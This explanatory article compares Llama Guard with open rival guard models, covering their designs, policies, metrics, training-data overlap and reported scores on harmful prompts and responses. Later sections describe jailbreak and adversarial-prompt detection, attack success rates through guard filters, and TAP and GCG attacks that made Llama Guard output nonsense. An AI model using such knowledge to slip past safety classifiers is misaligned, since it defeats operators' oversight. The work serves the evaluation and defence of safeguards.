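# Open guard models and their reported comparisons with Llama Guard

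## How Llama Guard and its open rivals classify text

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one alongside the chatbot's own model to check the user's message before the chatbot responds, the chatbot's answer before the user reads it, or both. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, the first widely used open guard model (one whose weights anyone can download). NVIDIA (Aegis), the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard), Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) have since published their own.

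Before Llama Guard, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation API scored text for toxicity and similar harms. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, argued that such tools suit chatbots badly because they apply the same test to users' requests and chatbots' replies, their list of harms is fixed, and outsiders can't retrain them or run them on their own computers.

### Input and output

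A Llama Guard query has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages (prompt harm) or the chatbot's (response harm); a safety policy, which is a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions of what each one allows and forbids; the conversation; and a description of the output format. The model returns "safe", or "unsafe" and, on a second line, the codes of the violated categories.

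Llama Guard uses a single set of weights to classify both user messages and chatbot answers, and only the wording of the instruction changes. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe and gets the code for criminal planning. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, requires leaving out the chatbot's answer when the guard model judges the user's message, and including both when it judges the answer.

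Llama Guard can also give a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its first token is "unsafe". This works because "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The operator chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Meta's model card for the third generation, which Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reproduces, describes the same procedure. To score one category alone, the operator deletes the other categories from the policy and again reads the probability of "unsafe" as the first token.

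Meta trained Llama Guard to make its output depend on the policy in the query. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, generated answers with an internal Llama model, and had Meta's in-house red team label 13,997 prompt–response pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three quarters of these. In some training examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe", so the correct label for the same text could change with the policy. Operators can therefore write new categories into the query, with or without a few examples of each, instead of retraining the model.

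The training data contain few examples for some categories. Of the labelled prompts, 3,915 fall under criminal planning, but only 166 fall under guns and illegal weapons and 89 under suicide and self-harm.

### The four generations

"Better than Llama Guard" can refer to any of four models. Llama Guard 1 dates from December 2023 and has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, was out by April 2024, when a mirror of Meta's repository on the code-hosting site OpenI included its folder. Llama Guard 3 seems to date from July 2024, based on a file name listed in Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B*. It is built on Llama 3.1 8B, works in eight languages, and has fourteen categories, which follow a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons.

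Llama Guard 4 came out on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. It has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. According to Meta's model card, copied in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta made it by pruning Llama 4 Scout, whose layers divide work among many "experts". Meta kept the one expert in each of these layers that every token passes through, discarded the other sixteen, and fine-tuned the remaining model.

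The policy changed along with the model. For example, the fourteen-category policy treats specialized medical, legal or financial advice as a violation, while the six-category policy has no category for it. Neither policy has a category for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised or reframed to get past a model's safety training. Meta covers those with two separate, much smaller classifiers, which its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents.

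Llama Guard 4 appears to be the newest generation as of late 2026. Meta's developer site still listed it as the current Llama Guard after adding Muse Glimmer, an open model from August 2026. Muse Glimmer's model card, meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, recommends deploying the model with "additional guardrails".

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Most of the comparisons use a few metrics. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A guard model flags 80 prompts, and 60 of those are harmful.

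- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful: 60/80, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard model flags: 60/100, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67.

Accuracy here would be 94%, but a guard model that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. F1 leaves out the 880 harmless prompts that the guard model in this example correctly let through, so it does not reward a model for flagging nothing.

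F1 measures a guard model's performance at one threshold. With a lower threshold, the same model might flag 120 prompts, 75 of them harmful. Precision would fall to 0.63 and recall would rise to 0.75. F1 would barely change, at 0.68, although the model would wrongly block 45 prompts instead of 20. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers every possible threshold. The curve plots precision against recall at each one. A guard model gets an AUPRC of 1 if it scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and about 0.10 on this test set if it assigns scores at random, because 10% of the prompts are harmful.

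The two metrics can differ widely for the same model. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) measured an AUPRC of 0.930 but an F1 of only 0.62 for Llama Guard 1 on their own test data. This suggests that the model ranked the items well but that its threshold between safe and unsafe was wrong for that policy.

F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. The guard model in the example wrongly flags 20 of 900 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 2.2%. If it kept that rate and its recall of 0.60 on a set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, its precision would rise to 0.96 and its F1 to 0.74. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on this proportion, and Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 reports both. The card omits comparisons with competitors' models on the grounds that they follow different safety policies.

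### The five rivals

The table lists the original Llama Guard and the versions of rival models for which developers published designs and results. These are not necessarily each developer's latest versions. For example, NVIDIA has since released NemoGuard-8B, which Alibaba used as a baseline in its tests of Qwen3Guard.

| Guard model | Base model | Training data | Tasks | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
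| Llama Guard 1 (Meta, 2023) | Llama 2 7B | About 10,500 labelled prompt–response pairs | Prompt harm, response harm | Safe or unsafe, plus categories |
| Aegis Defensive and Permissive (NVIDIA, 2024) | Llama Guard 1 | 11,000 annotated samples | Prompt harm, response harm | Safe or unsafe, plus categories |
| WildGuard (AI2, 2024) | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86,759 items, mostly synthetic | Prompt harm, response harm, refusal detection | One label for each task, no categories |
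| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 10,500 examples, mostly synthetic | Prompt harm, response harm | Yes or No with a probability, one policy per query |
| Granite Guardian (IBM, 2024) | Granite 3.0 (2B, 8B) | About 10,000 human-labelled pairs, plus synthetic data | Prompt harm, response harm, jailbreaks, retrieval errors | Yes or No with a confidence score, one risk per query |
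| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | Qwen3 (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | 1.19 million samples, human-labelled and synthetic | Prompt harm, response harm, refusal detection | Safe, controversial or unsafe, plus category and (for responses) refusal |

Two of the Aegis models are Llama Guard 1 with further training. Ghosh and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train small additional matrices, and replaced Meta's policy with a longer one of their own. Because the underlying network is the same, any difference from Llama Guard comes from the new data and policy.

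The longer policy includes a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases, which Aegis Defensive learned to treat as unsafe and Aegis Permissive as safe. The choice affects about one in eight items in the Aegis test set (148 of 1,199). Agreement among the human annotators was roughly 74%, and they labelled each dialogue as a whole, without separate labels for the prompt and the response. NVIDIA also trained a third model on its own 43-billion-parameter NeMo network and proposed an algorithm that learns over time which of several guard models to rely on.

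AI2 built WildGuard to judge in one pass whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. Llama Guard does not perform the last task, refusal detection. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) assembled 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt–response pairs, covering both vanilla prompts, which state a request directly, and adversarial ones, which disguise or reframe it.

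GPT-4 supplied many of the WildGuard labels. When the researchers had people check 500 of them, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of prompt harm labels and 95% of refusal labels, but only 82% of response harm labels. Response harm seems to be the hardest of the three to label. Rao and colleagues also tried several base models, found small differences between them, and concluded that the training data mattered most. WildGuard does not report which category of harm it has found, so an operator cannot use its output to block weapons advice while allowing profanity.

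Google took nearly the opposite approach with ShieldGemma. Each query contains one policy, such as the definition of hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, turned the answer into a score by comparing the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". At the settings used in its tests the formula reduces to

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The team based its overall verdict on the highest score across all harms. An operator can set a different threshold for each harm this way, but must run the model once per policy.

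The team deliberately used the same amount of training data as Llama Guard 1, 10,500 examples. It generated most of a much larger pool with Google's Gemini model, then selected examples that were varied and difficult for an earlier Gemma model to classify. Three human raters labelled each selected example. The team reports AUPRC and what it calls "optimal F1", which normally means F1 at the threshold that maximizes it. WildGuard outputs only a label in these tests, so its F1 isn't tuned this way.

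Granite Guardian also handles one question at a time. Each query contains the text, the part of the conversation to examine and the definition of a risk, and the model outputs "Yes" or "No". Operators can write their own definition or use one of IBM's, which cover a general "harm" category and narrower ones such as social bias, violence and profanity. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) included jailbreaking among the built-in risks in *Granite Guardian*. Their annotators also marked refusals, but refusal is not one of the risks the finished model detects.

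Granite Guardian differs from the other guard models by covering errors in retrieval-augmented generation, where a chatbot looks up documents and then answers from them. It can check whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether the answer addresses the question, and whether the text supports the answer. Padhi and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat* in July 1964 and that Mekas was born on December 24, 1922. An answer that gives Mekas's date of birth as the date of the screening fails the last check. A guard model that looks only for harm isn't designed to flag this answer, because nothing in it is harmful.

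Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, is the most recent of the five and has by far the most training data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that covers 119 languages and dialects and outputs a safety label and a category. For responses, it adds a line recording whether the chatbot refused. Its policy includes a jailbreak category that applies only to prompts. A streaming variant judges a response token by token as the chatbot writes it.

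Qwen3Guard's safety label is safe, unsafe or controversial. Operators can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Defensive and Permissive versions of Aegis offer a similar choice, but NVIDIA had to train a separate model for each, while a single Qwen3Guard model supports both modes.

NVIDIA's annotators chose the middle label, "Needs Caution", when a case looked ambiguous to them. The Qwen Team used classifiers to assign its middle label. It split its training data in half, trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on each half by varying the balance of safe and unsafe examples, and ran them on the other half. It labeled an item "controversial" when the strict and lenient classifiers disagreed, so the label may or may not mark text that people would argue about.

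## Reported scores on harmful prompts and responses

Each of the five developers published a comparison in which its guard model beat some version of Llama Guard. The table shows the main results, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Guard model | Test data | Metric | Score | Llama Guard's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | NVIDIA's own test set | F1 | 0.85 | 0.62 (version 1) |
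| WildGuard | Five public prompt sets | Average F1 | 0.861 | 0.770 (version 2) |
| WildGuard | Four public response sets | Average F1 | 0.824 | 0.730 (version 2) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Two public prompt sets | Average AUPRC | 0.845 | 0.737 (version 1) |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Public prompt and response sets, pooled | F1 | 0.758 | 0.723 (version 2) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Seven English prompt sets | Average F1 | 0.900 | 0.794 (version 3) |
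| Qwen3Guard 8B | Seven English response sets | Average F1 | 0.839 | 0.707 (version 3) |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the test sets, metrics and baselines differ. The papers also calculate percentage leads differently. Google's "+10.8%" for ShieldGemma is a lead of 10.8 points, or 0.108 on this scale. Rao and colleagues use ratios, so the 1.8% lead they report for WildGuard over GPT-4 on prompts is a lead of 1.5 points (0.861 against 0.846).

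### Prompts and responses

WildGuard scored about nine points higher than Llama Guard 2 on both prompts and responses, but the best open competitors came closer. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, both Aegis models averaged 0.800 on prompts, 6.1 points behind WildGuard. On responses, an open classifier called MD-Judge averaged 0.809, only 1.5 points behind.

In the same tests, Aegis Defensive scored higher than Llama Guard 2 on prompts (0.800 against 0.770) but much lower on responses (0.623 against 0.730). The cause may be NVIDIA's training data, in which annotators gave each dialogue a single label. If a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot gives a harmless answer, labeling the whole dialogue "unsafe" could teach the model to flag the answer too.

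### Thresholds

Ghosh and colleagues report a gain of 23 F1 points for Aegis Defensive, the largest in the table. AUPRC on the same data rose by only about one point, from 0.930 to 0.941. NVIDIA's extra training therefore barely improved the model's ranking of the texts, and most of the F1 gain came from moving the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Aegis Permissive supports the same conclusion, since its AUPRC is also 0.941 but its F1 is 0.76. An operator could probably have obtained part of the improvement by lowering Llama Guard's threshold, without retraining. Llama Guard was also at a disadvantage because it applied Meta's six-category policy to texts that NVIDIA had labelled under its own longer policy.

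On other test sets, Aegis Defensive sometimes did worse than Llama Guard. On OpenAI Moderation, a set of 1,680 web texts labeled for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content, it scored an F1 of 0.68, against 0.76 for Llama Guard, with almost identical AUPRC. ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a public chatbot, gives better evidence that the training helped. On that set, AUPRC rose from 0.664 to 0.699 and F1 from 0.58 to 0.64.

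Google's claim of a 10.8-point lead uses AUPRC, so it does not depend on a threshold. It is the average lead of ShieldGemma 9B over Llama Guard 1 on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat:

(0.907 + 0.782) / 2 − (0.847 + 0.626) / 2 = 0.108.

ShieldGemma leads Llama Guard by 6 points on OpenAI Moderation and almost 16 on ToxicChat. Google took Llama Guard's scores from earlier papers rather than running the model itself. The ToxicChat score it used, 0.626, is the one Meta had published. Ghosh and colleagues had rerun the model and obtained 0.664, in a paper Google also cites as a source of baseline scores. With that score, ShieldGemma's average lead falls to 8.9 points.

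The other headline claim in *ShieldGemma* is a 4.3-point lead over WildGuard in F1, using a threshold optimized for ShieldGemma but not for WildGuard. Even so, WildGuard scored higher on ToxicChat (0.708 against 0.694). The whole lead comes from OpenAI Moderation, where ShieldGemma scored 0.821 and WildGuard 0.721. For that test, Google gave ShieldGemma the definitions OpenAI had written for the dataset, which WildGuard cannot use.

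Google tested how well the models classify responses using only its own data, which it had produced with the same method as ShieldGemma's training data. On this data, ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 score of 0.753 and WildGuard had 0.656. Google published no Llama Guard score for responses, so ShieldGemma's reported advantage over Llama Guard applies only to prompts.

Padhi and colleagues measured higher recall for IBM's Granite Guardian 8B than for Llama Guard 2 (0.735 against 0.627), but lower precision (0.781 against 0.852). Granite Guardian caught more harmful text, but a larger share of what it flagged was harmless. Its AUPRC was higher, at 0.846 against 0.822, so it seems to be slightly better at ranking harmful text above harmless text, as well as more likely to flag text.

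Although the larger Granite Guardian model scored higher overall, Llama Guard 2 did better on OpenAI Moderation (0.758 against 0.745) and on harmful responses to XSTest, a set built to catch excessive caution (0.908 against 0.849). The smaller Granite Guardian 2B scored below Llama Guard 2 overall, with an F1 of 0.674. IBM's pooled data also include a refusal test, in which every answer that complies with the request counts as harmful.

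### Policies and modes

Padhi and colleagues at IBM measured much lower F1 scores for ShieldGemma 9B than Google had reported. They measured 0.234 on OpenAI Moderation, compared with Google's 0.821, and 0.181 on ToxicChat, compared with Google's 0.694.

Most of the difference between Google's and IBM's scores for ShieldGemma probably comes from the policy. Google combined the model's scores for all of its harms, while IBM ran only the "Dangerous Content" policy, which covers subjects such as weapons, terrorism and suicide. Under that policy, "No" can be the correct answer for a sexual or hateful text that the dataset labels harmful. IBM also used the model's plain yes-or-no answer instead of an optimized threshold. Across IBM's pooled data, ShieldGemma 9B had a precision of 0.886 and a recall of 0.262, as one would expect from a model prompted to detect only some of the harms.

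Scores reported on the same dataset can also come from different tests. On SafeRLHF, a set of answers to risky prompts, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 0.516 in AI2's tests and 0.743 in IBM's. IBM used a sample of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers. Since F1 depends on the share of harmful items, the sampling may explain much of the gap.

Alibaba's Qwen Team gave Qwen3Guard strict and loose modes to handle differences between policies. Strict mode counts "controversial" items as unsafe. The 8B model did better in strict mode on the Aegis test set (0.914, against 0.760 in loose mode) but better in loose mode on ToxicChat (0.828, against 0.689 in strict mode). The headline averages in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use the better mode for each test set. The next table adds the averages for a single fixed mode, recalculated from the individual scores.

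| Guard model | English prompts, average F1 | English responses, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each set | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict throughout | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose throughout | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.870 | 0.740 |
| WildGuard | 0.858 | 0.799 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.759 | 0.675 |

In a fixed mode, Qwen3Guard no longer leads on English prompts. It scores just below PolyGuard, an open multilingual guard model, and about the same as WildGuard. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 10.6 points to about 7. Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3 on both tasks.

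One argument for Alibaba's method is that two settings are more useful than one to an operator who knows how strict its own rules are and can choose a mode in advance. However, the operator has to choose before seeing the correct labels, and the other models in the table had only one setting.

The Qwen Team compared two 4B versions, one trained with the "controversial" label and one without, before a last round of cleaning the training data. On prompts, the version without the label averages 0.858, while the version with it averages 0.856 in strict mode and 0.851 in loose mode. The label makes the model adjustable, but it did not make the model more accurate in either mode.

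Qwen3Guard's lead is more consistent on responses, where it beats WildGuard by 2.5 to 3.7 points in either mode. One of the seven response sets is Alibaba's own collection of reasoning traces and answers from reasoning models, and without it the lead falls to between 0.9 and 2.2 points. The gap to Llama Guard is much larger in other languages. On RTP-LX, a prompt set in 40 languages, Qwen3Guard 8B averaged 0.850 in strict mode and Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.466.

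The Qwen Team observed that test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label responses. It suggested that some label borderline questions as safe and rely on the chatbot to answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticizes existing benchmarks more broadly for relying on ad hoc lists of risks that are not based on standardized safety policies.

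### Overlapping training and test data

Several of the guard models were trained on material that resembles the test sets. The main common source is HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Meta used its harmlessness prompts for Llama Guard 1, and NVIDIA, AI2 and IBM also took training prompts from it. Google included 14,000 HH-RLHF examples in the pool of 134,000 from which it selected ShieldGemma's data. The Aegis test prompts also come from HH-RLHF, as do some of the prompts in BeaverTails, a large set of labelled answers. SafeRLHF reuses BeaverTails prompts. AI2 also trained WildGuard on prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis training set.

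Even if no prompt appears in both training and test data, a model can benefit from training on similar prompts. The scores fit this explanation. On Aegis prompts, WildGuard scored 0.894 and Llama Guard 2 scored 0.718. On OpenAI Moderation, which doesn't come from HH-RLHF, Llama Guard 2 scored higher, with 0.761 to WildGuard's 0.721. But Llama Guard 1 also trained on HH-RLHF and scored 0.741 on Aegis, so similar prompts are not enough by themselves. The labels also matter, and Meta had labelled its prompts under a narrower policy.

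Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without any of the existing prompts written by annotators, the part of its data that includes HH-RLHF and the Aegis prompts. Average F1 on the public sets fell from 0.861 to 0.848 for prompts and from 0.824 to 0.764 for responses. Both averages stayed above Llama Guard 2's 0.770 and 0.730. The overlap therefore can't account for most of WildGuard's lead on prompts, though it might account for much of the lead on responses.

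In another run, removing real chatbot users' messages from the training data lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. These messages made up only 1,888 of the 86,759 training items. ToxicChat also consists of real users' messages, so a small amount of similar text seems to have had a large effect.

### Tests by outside groups

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets with tests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Its public leaderboard opened in 2025. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, including the first three. The leading Granite models scored 85% or 86%, while the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%.

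This is better evidence for Granite Guardian than IBM's own comparison, because IBM did not choose the datasets or how its competitors' models were run. The result is also notable because IBM had trained the models only on English data. The ranking did not include Qwen3Guard, so it does not show how Granite Guardian compares with it.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 models on 79,331 texts. They ranked the models by recall, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than blocking harmless content. Qwen3Guard 4B came first with a recall of 83.97%, and Llama Guard 4 came twelfth with 33.32%.

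The reported figures also include precision, and the false positive rates in the table below are calculated from them. The last row shows the scores a model would get by flagging every text.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 0.840 | 0.46 | 0.756 |
| WildGuard | 0.738 | 0.33 | 0.734 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 0.468 | 0.07 | 0.613 |
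| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.455 | 0.12 | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.333 | 0.11 | 0.468 |
| Flagging every text | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.707 |

Qwen3Guard ranked first, but in doing so it flagged almost half of the safe texts. Its F1 is only about five points higher than that of a model that flags everything. In loose mode, its recall would have put it tenth. Harsh and colleagues also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is based on both kinds of error and both kinds of correct answer. By that measure, strict-mode Qwen3Guard ranks fifth, behind WildGuard, Granite Guardian and two others.

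Llama Guard 4 performs poorly even after accounting for its tendency to flag less. Qwen3Guard in loose mode caught more of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged fewer of the safe ones, so changing Llama Guard 4's threshold would probably not close the gap on these data.

The data are a poor match for what Llama Guard is meant to do, though. About 85% of the texts, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text snippets scored for toxicity by Google's Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. The test therefore largely measures agreement with an older toxicity classifier. Each score is also an average over the text's opening and its continuation. Harsh and colleagues say they tested only prompts, so some labels may depend on words that the guard models never saw.

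Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent texts but only 12% of the profane ones, and its policy has no category for profanity. On StrongREJECT, a small set of requests that a chatbot should refuse, it caught 93% of the 154 prompts in the study, while Qwen3Guard caught 55% even in strict mode. An operator who wants to stop dangerous requests and doesn't mind swearing could reasonably give the StrongREJECT result more weight than the overall ranking.

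The newest comparison is Artificial Analysis' 2026 *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The company tested only prompts, using 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from AI2's WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. It averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight and reported recall separately from the share of safe prompts that each model let through. It concluded that no single guard model is best, because some catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones.

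Artificial Analysis did this work in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several of its own models in the comparison. One of them, documented in NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety*, is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B that accepts images and text. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently, and it published its prompts, so others can check or repeat the work.

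Those prompts show how much the tester has to decide. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard ran with their built-in policies. For ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy each and used it on all three datasets. ShieldGemma's covered hate, harassment, fraud and privacy as well as weapons and self-harm, which avoids the worst of the mismatch in IBM's test. Artificial Analysis also had to count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" answers as either safe or unsafe, a choice that changes the 8B model's F1 on ToxicChat by 14 points in Alibaba's own results. WildGuard had an advantage on WildGuardTest because AI2 generated the test's prompts with the same method as much of the model's training data.

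## Detecting harm in adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt can be harmful or benign, because people also put harmless questions in elaborate or suspicious-looking wording. A guard model can look for the harmful request under the disguise, or for the disguise itself. A model that looks only for the disguise would flag a disguised request for a cake recipe and miss an undisguised request for bomb instructions, while a model that looks for the harmful request would do the opposite.

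Llama Guard's policy has no jailbreak category, so it has to recognise the harm in an adversarial prompt. Meta offers a separate model, Prompt Guard 2, which it restricted to recognising explicit jailbreaking techniques. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian cover both harm and jailbreaking. Qwen3Guard's jailbreak category is for explicit attempts to override a chatbot's instructions or training. Even people seem to find jailbreaks hard to define. IBM's annotators agreed less on jailbreaking (0.725) than on any other prompt category (at least 0.817).

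Test sets often mix harm detection with jailbreak detection. ToxicChat labels toxic prompts and jailbreaks separately, but Padhi and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it had either label. In *GuardNet* (2026), a small attack detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on one public test and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* presents this gap as evidence of memorization, but despite the benchmark's name, these prompts are direct requests, half of them harmful and half benign. A model that detects only disguised requests should flag none of them, which would also give an F1 of zero.

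### WildGuardTest

AI2's WildGuardTest provides the most detailed comparison of vanilla and adversarial prompts. Rao and colleagues started with 1,725 synthetic prompt–response pairs. They had made the adversarial prompts by rewriting direct requests, both harmful and benign, in styles collected from real users' jailbreak attempts. Three people labelled each pair, and the researchers took the majority label, dropping items on which no two annotators agreed. They then had GPT-4 label the remaining items and rechecked those where it disagreed with the majority.

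Annotators agreed only moderately on whether prompts were harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Small differences between guard models on this test are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. The GPT-4 check may also have helped WildGuard a little, since GPT-4 supplied many of WildGuard's training labels.

The differences on adversarial prompts were not small:

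| Model | F1, vanilla prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 0.816 | 11.8 |
| WildGuard | 0.917 | 0.855 | 6.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.856 | 0.461 | 39.5 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.820 | 0.745 | 7.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.779 | 0.629 | 15.0 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.705 | 0.326 | 37.9 |

Llama Guard 2 is about six points behind WildGuard on vanilla prompts and 39 points behind on adversarial prompts. In WildGuard's training data, almost exactly half of the synthetic adversarial prompts are harmful. If the test has a similar balance, a model that flagged every adversarial prompt would get an F1 of about 0.67, well above the score of either version of Llama Guard.

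AI2 trained WildGuard on thousands of similar jailbreaks, but its synthetic adversarial data accounts for only about a fifth of its lead over Llama Guard 2 on adversarial prompts. When Rao and colleagues retrained the model without that data, F1 on these prompts fell from 0.855 to 0.771, still 31 points above Llama Guard 2. Removing any one of the other main data sources changed the score by a point or less.

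The Aegis results suggest that much of Llama Guard's weakness on adversarial prompts may come from a narrow policy and a tendency not to flag borderline text, rather than from a lack of jailbreaks in its training data. Ghosh and colleagues did not design their training data with jailbreaks in mind. Yet Aegis Defensive, which is built on Llama Guard 1, scored 42 points higher than that model on adversarial prompts and only 11.5 points higher on vanilla ones. Even the more lenient Aegis Permissive gained 30 points on adversarial prompts.

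A guard model that misses a jailbreak can still detect the harmful response. WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 2 is smaller on this task but still large, with F1 scores of 0.684 and 0.479 on responses to adversarial prompts. MD-Judge nearly matches WildGuard at 0.677, and GPT-4 scores higher than both at 0.736.

### Guard models as filters

Rao and colleagues also measured how many attacks get through when a guard model protects a chatbot. They sent 2,000 harmful and 250 benign adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a related AI2 dataset, to Tulu-2, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model. If the guard model flagged the prompt or the answer, the user got a refusal. GPT-4 then judged whether the final answer complied. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that got a compliant answer.

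| Filter on Tulu-2 | Attack success rate | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

About 48 attacks got past WildGuard, and about 1,060 got past Llama Guard 2. Refusal rates of 0.4% and 0.8% are too close to separate these two models, since they amount to one and two prompts out of 250. Aegis Defensive stopped most attacks but also blocked about 40 benign prompts.

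The choice of filter mattered much less for a version of Tulu-2 that AI2 had trained to resist this kind of attack. Its attack success rate was 2.3% with no filter, 1.9% with Llama Guard 2, and 0.7% with WildGuard.

The main objection to both experiments is that AI2 used the same method to generate WildGuard's adversarial training prompts, the adversarial part of WildGuardTest and the WildJailbreak prompts, so WildGuard was tested on new prompts in a style it had been trained on. The retraining experiment addresses this only in part, because Rao and colleagues did not repeat the filter test with the retrained model. They acknowledge that synthetic data may not match what people write, and that some models may score lower on WildGuardTest because they were built on other definitions of harm.

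This overlap also affects later work. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a guard model called Arbiter, trained on AI2's WildGuard data and tested on WildJailbreak. It describes the test as "out-of-domain" and reports an F1 of 0.976. The two datasets are separate, but AI2 generated their adversarial prompts in the same way. WildJailbreak's evaluation set also has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 250 benign ones, so a model that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.94.

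Alibaba's tests include newer models but give one score for all of WildGuardTest. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.889 in strict mode and 0.856 in loose mode, and WildGuard also scored 0.889. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.764, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.730 and ShieldGemma 9B scored 0.542. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.709 in AI2's tests, so the later generations have improved on it only modestly, and these totals don't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial prompts. The Qwen Team warns that paraphrasing and obfuscation may get past Qwen3Guard.

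### NVIDIA's and IBM's jailbreak tests

NVIDIA tested Llama Guard 1 and its own fine-tuned version of the model against two published attack methods, TAP and GCG. TAP succeeded 66.67% of the time against the original and 33.33% against the fine-tuned version. GCG never succeeded against either.

The TAP test was very small, and its exact size is unclear. Ghosh and colleagues say they used 30 prompts, but they report a success rate of 88.88% for NVIDIA's NeMo model before fine-tuning. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives that figure (26 would be 86.67% and 27 would be 90%). All the TAP percentages fit a sample of 9, 18 or 27. If the sample was 9, fine-tuning reduced the number of successful attacks from six to three.

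Most of the attacks made the guard model produce repeated words, nonsense or nothing at all, rather than label a harmful prompt as safe. An operator might stop many of these attacks without retraining the model by blocking any prompt for which it doesn't return a valid label. This would presumably block some harmless prompts too, but the test did not include any.

IBM's evidence is weaker. Granite Guardian caught every jailbreak in ToxicChat, a recall of 1.0, when the query included its jailbreak definition. But Padhi and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for this setting, and a model that flagged every prompt would have the same recall. They also don't give a Llama Guard score for comparison. Google's comparisons for ShieldGemma don't include a separate jailbreak score.

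### New prompts and contamination

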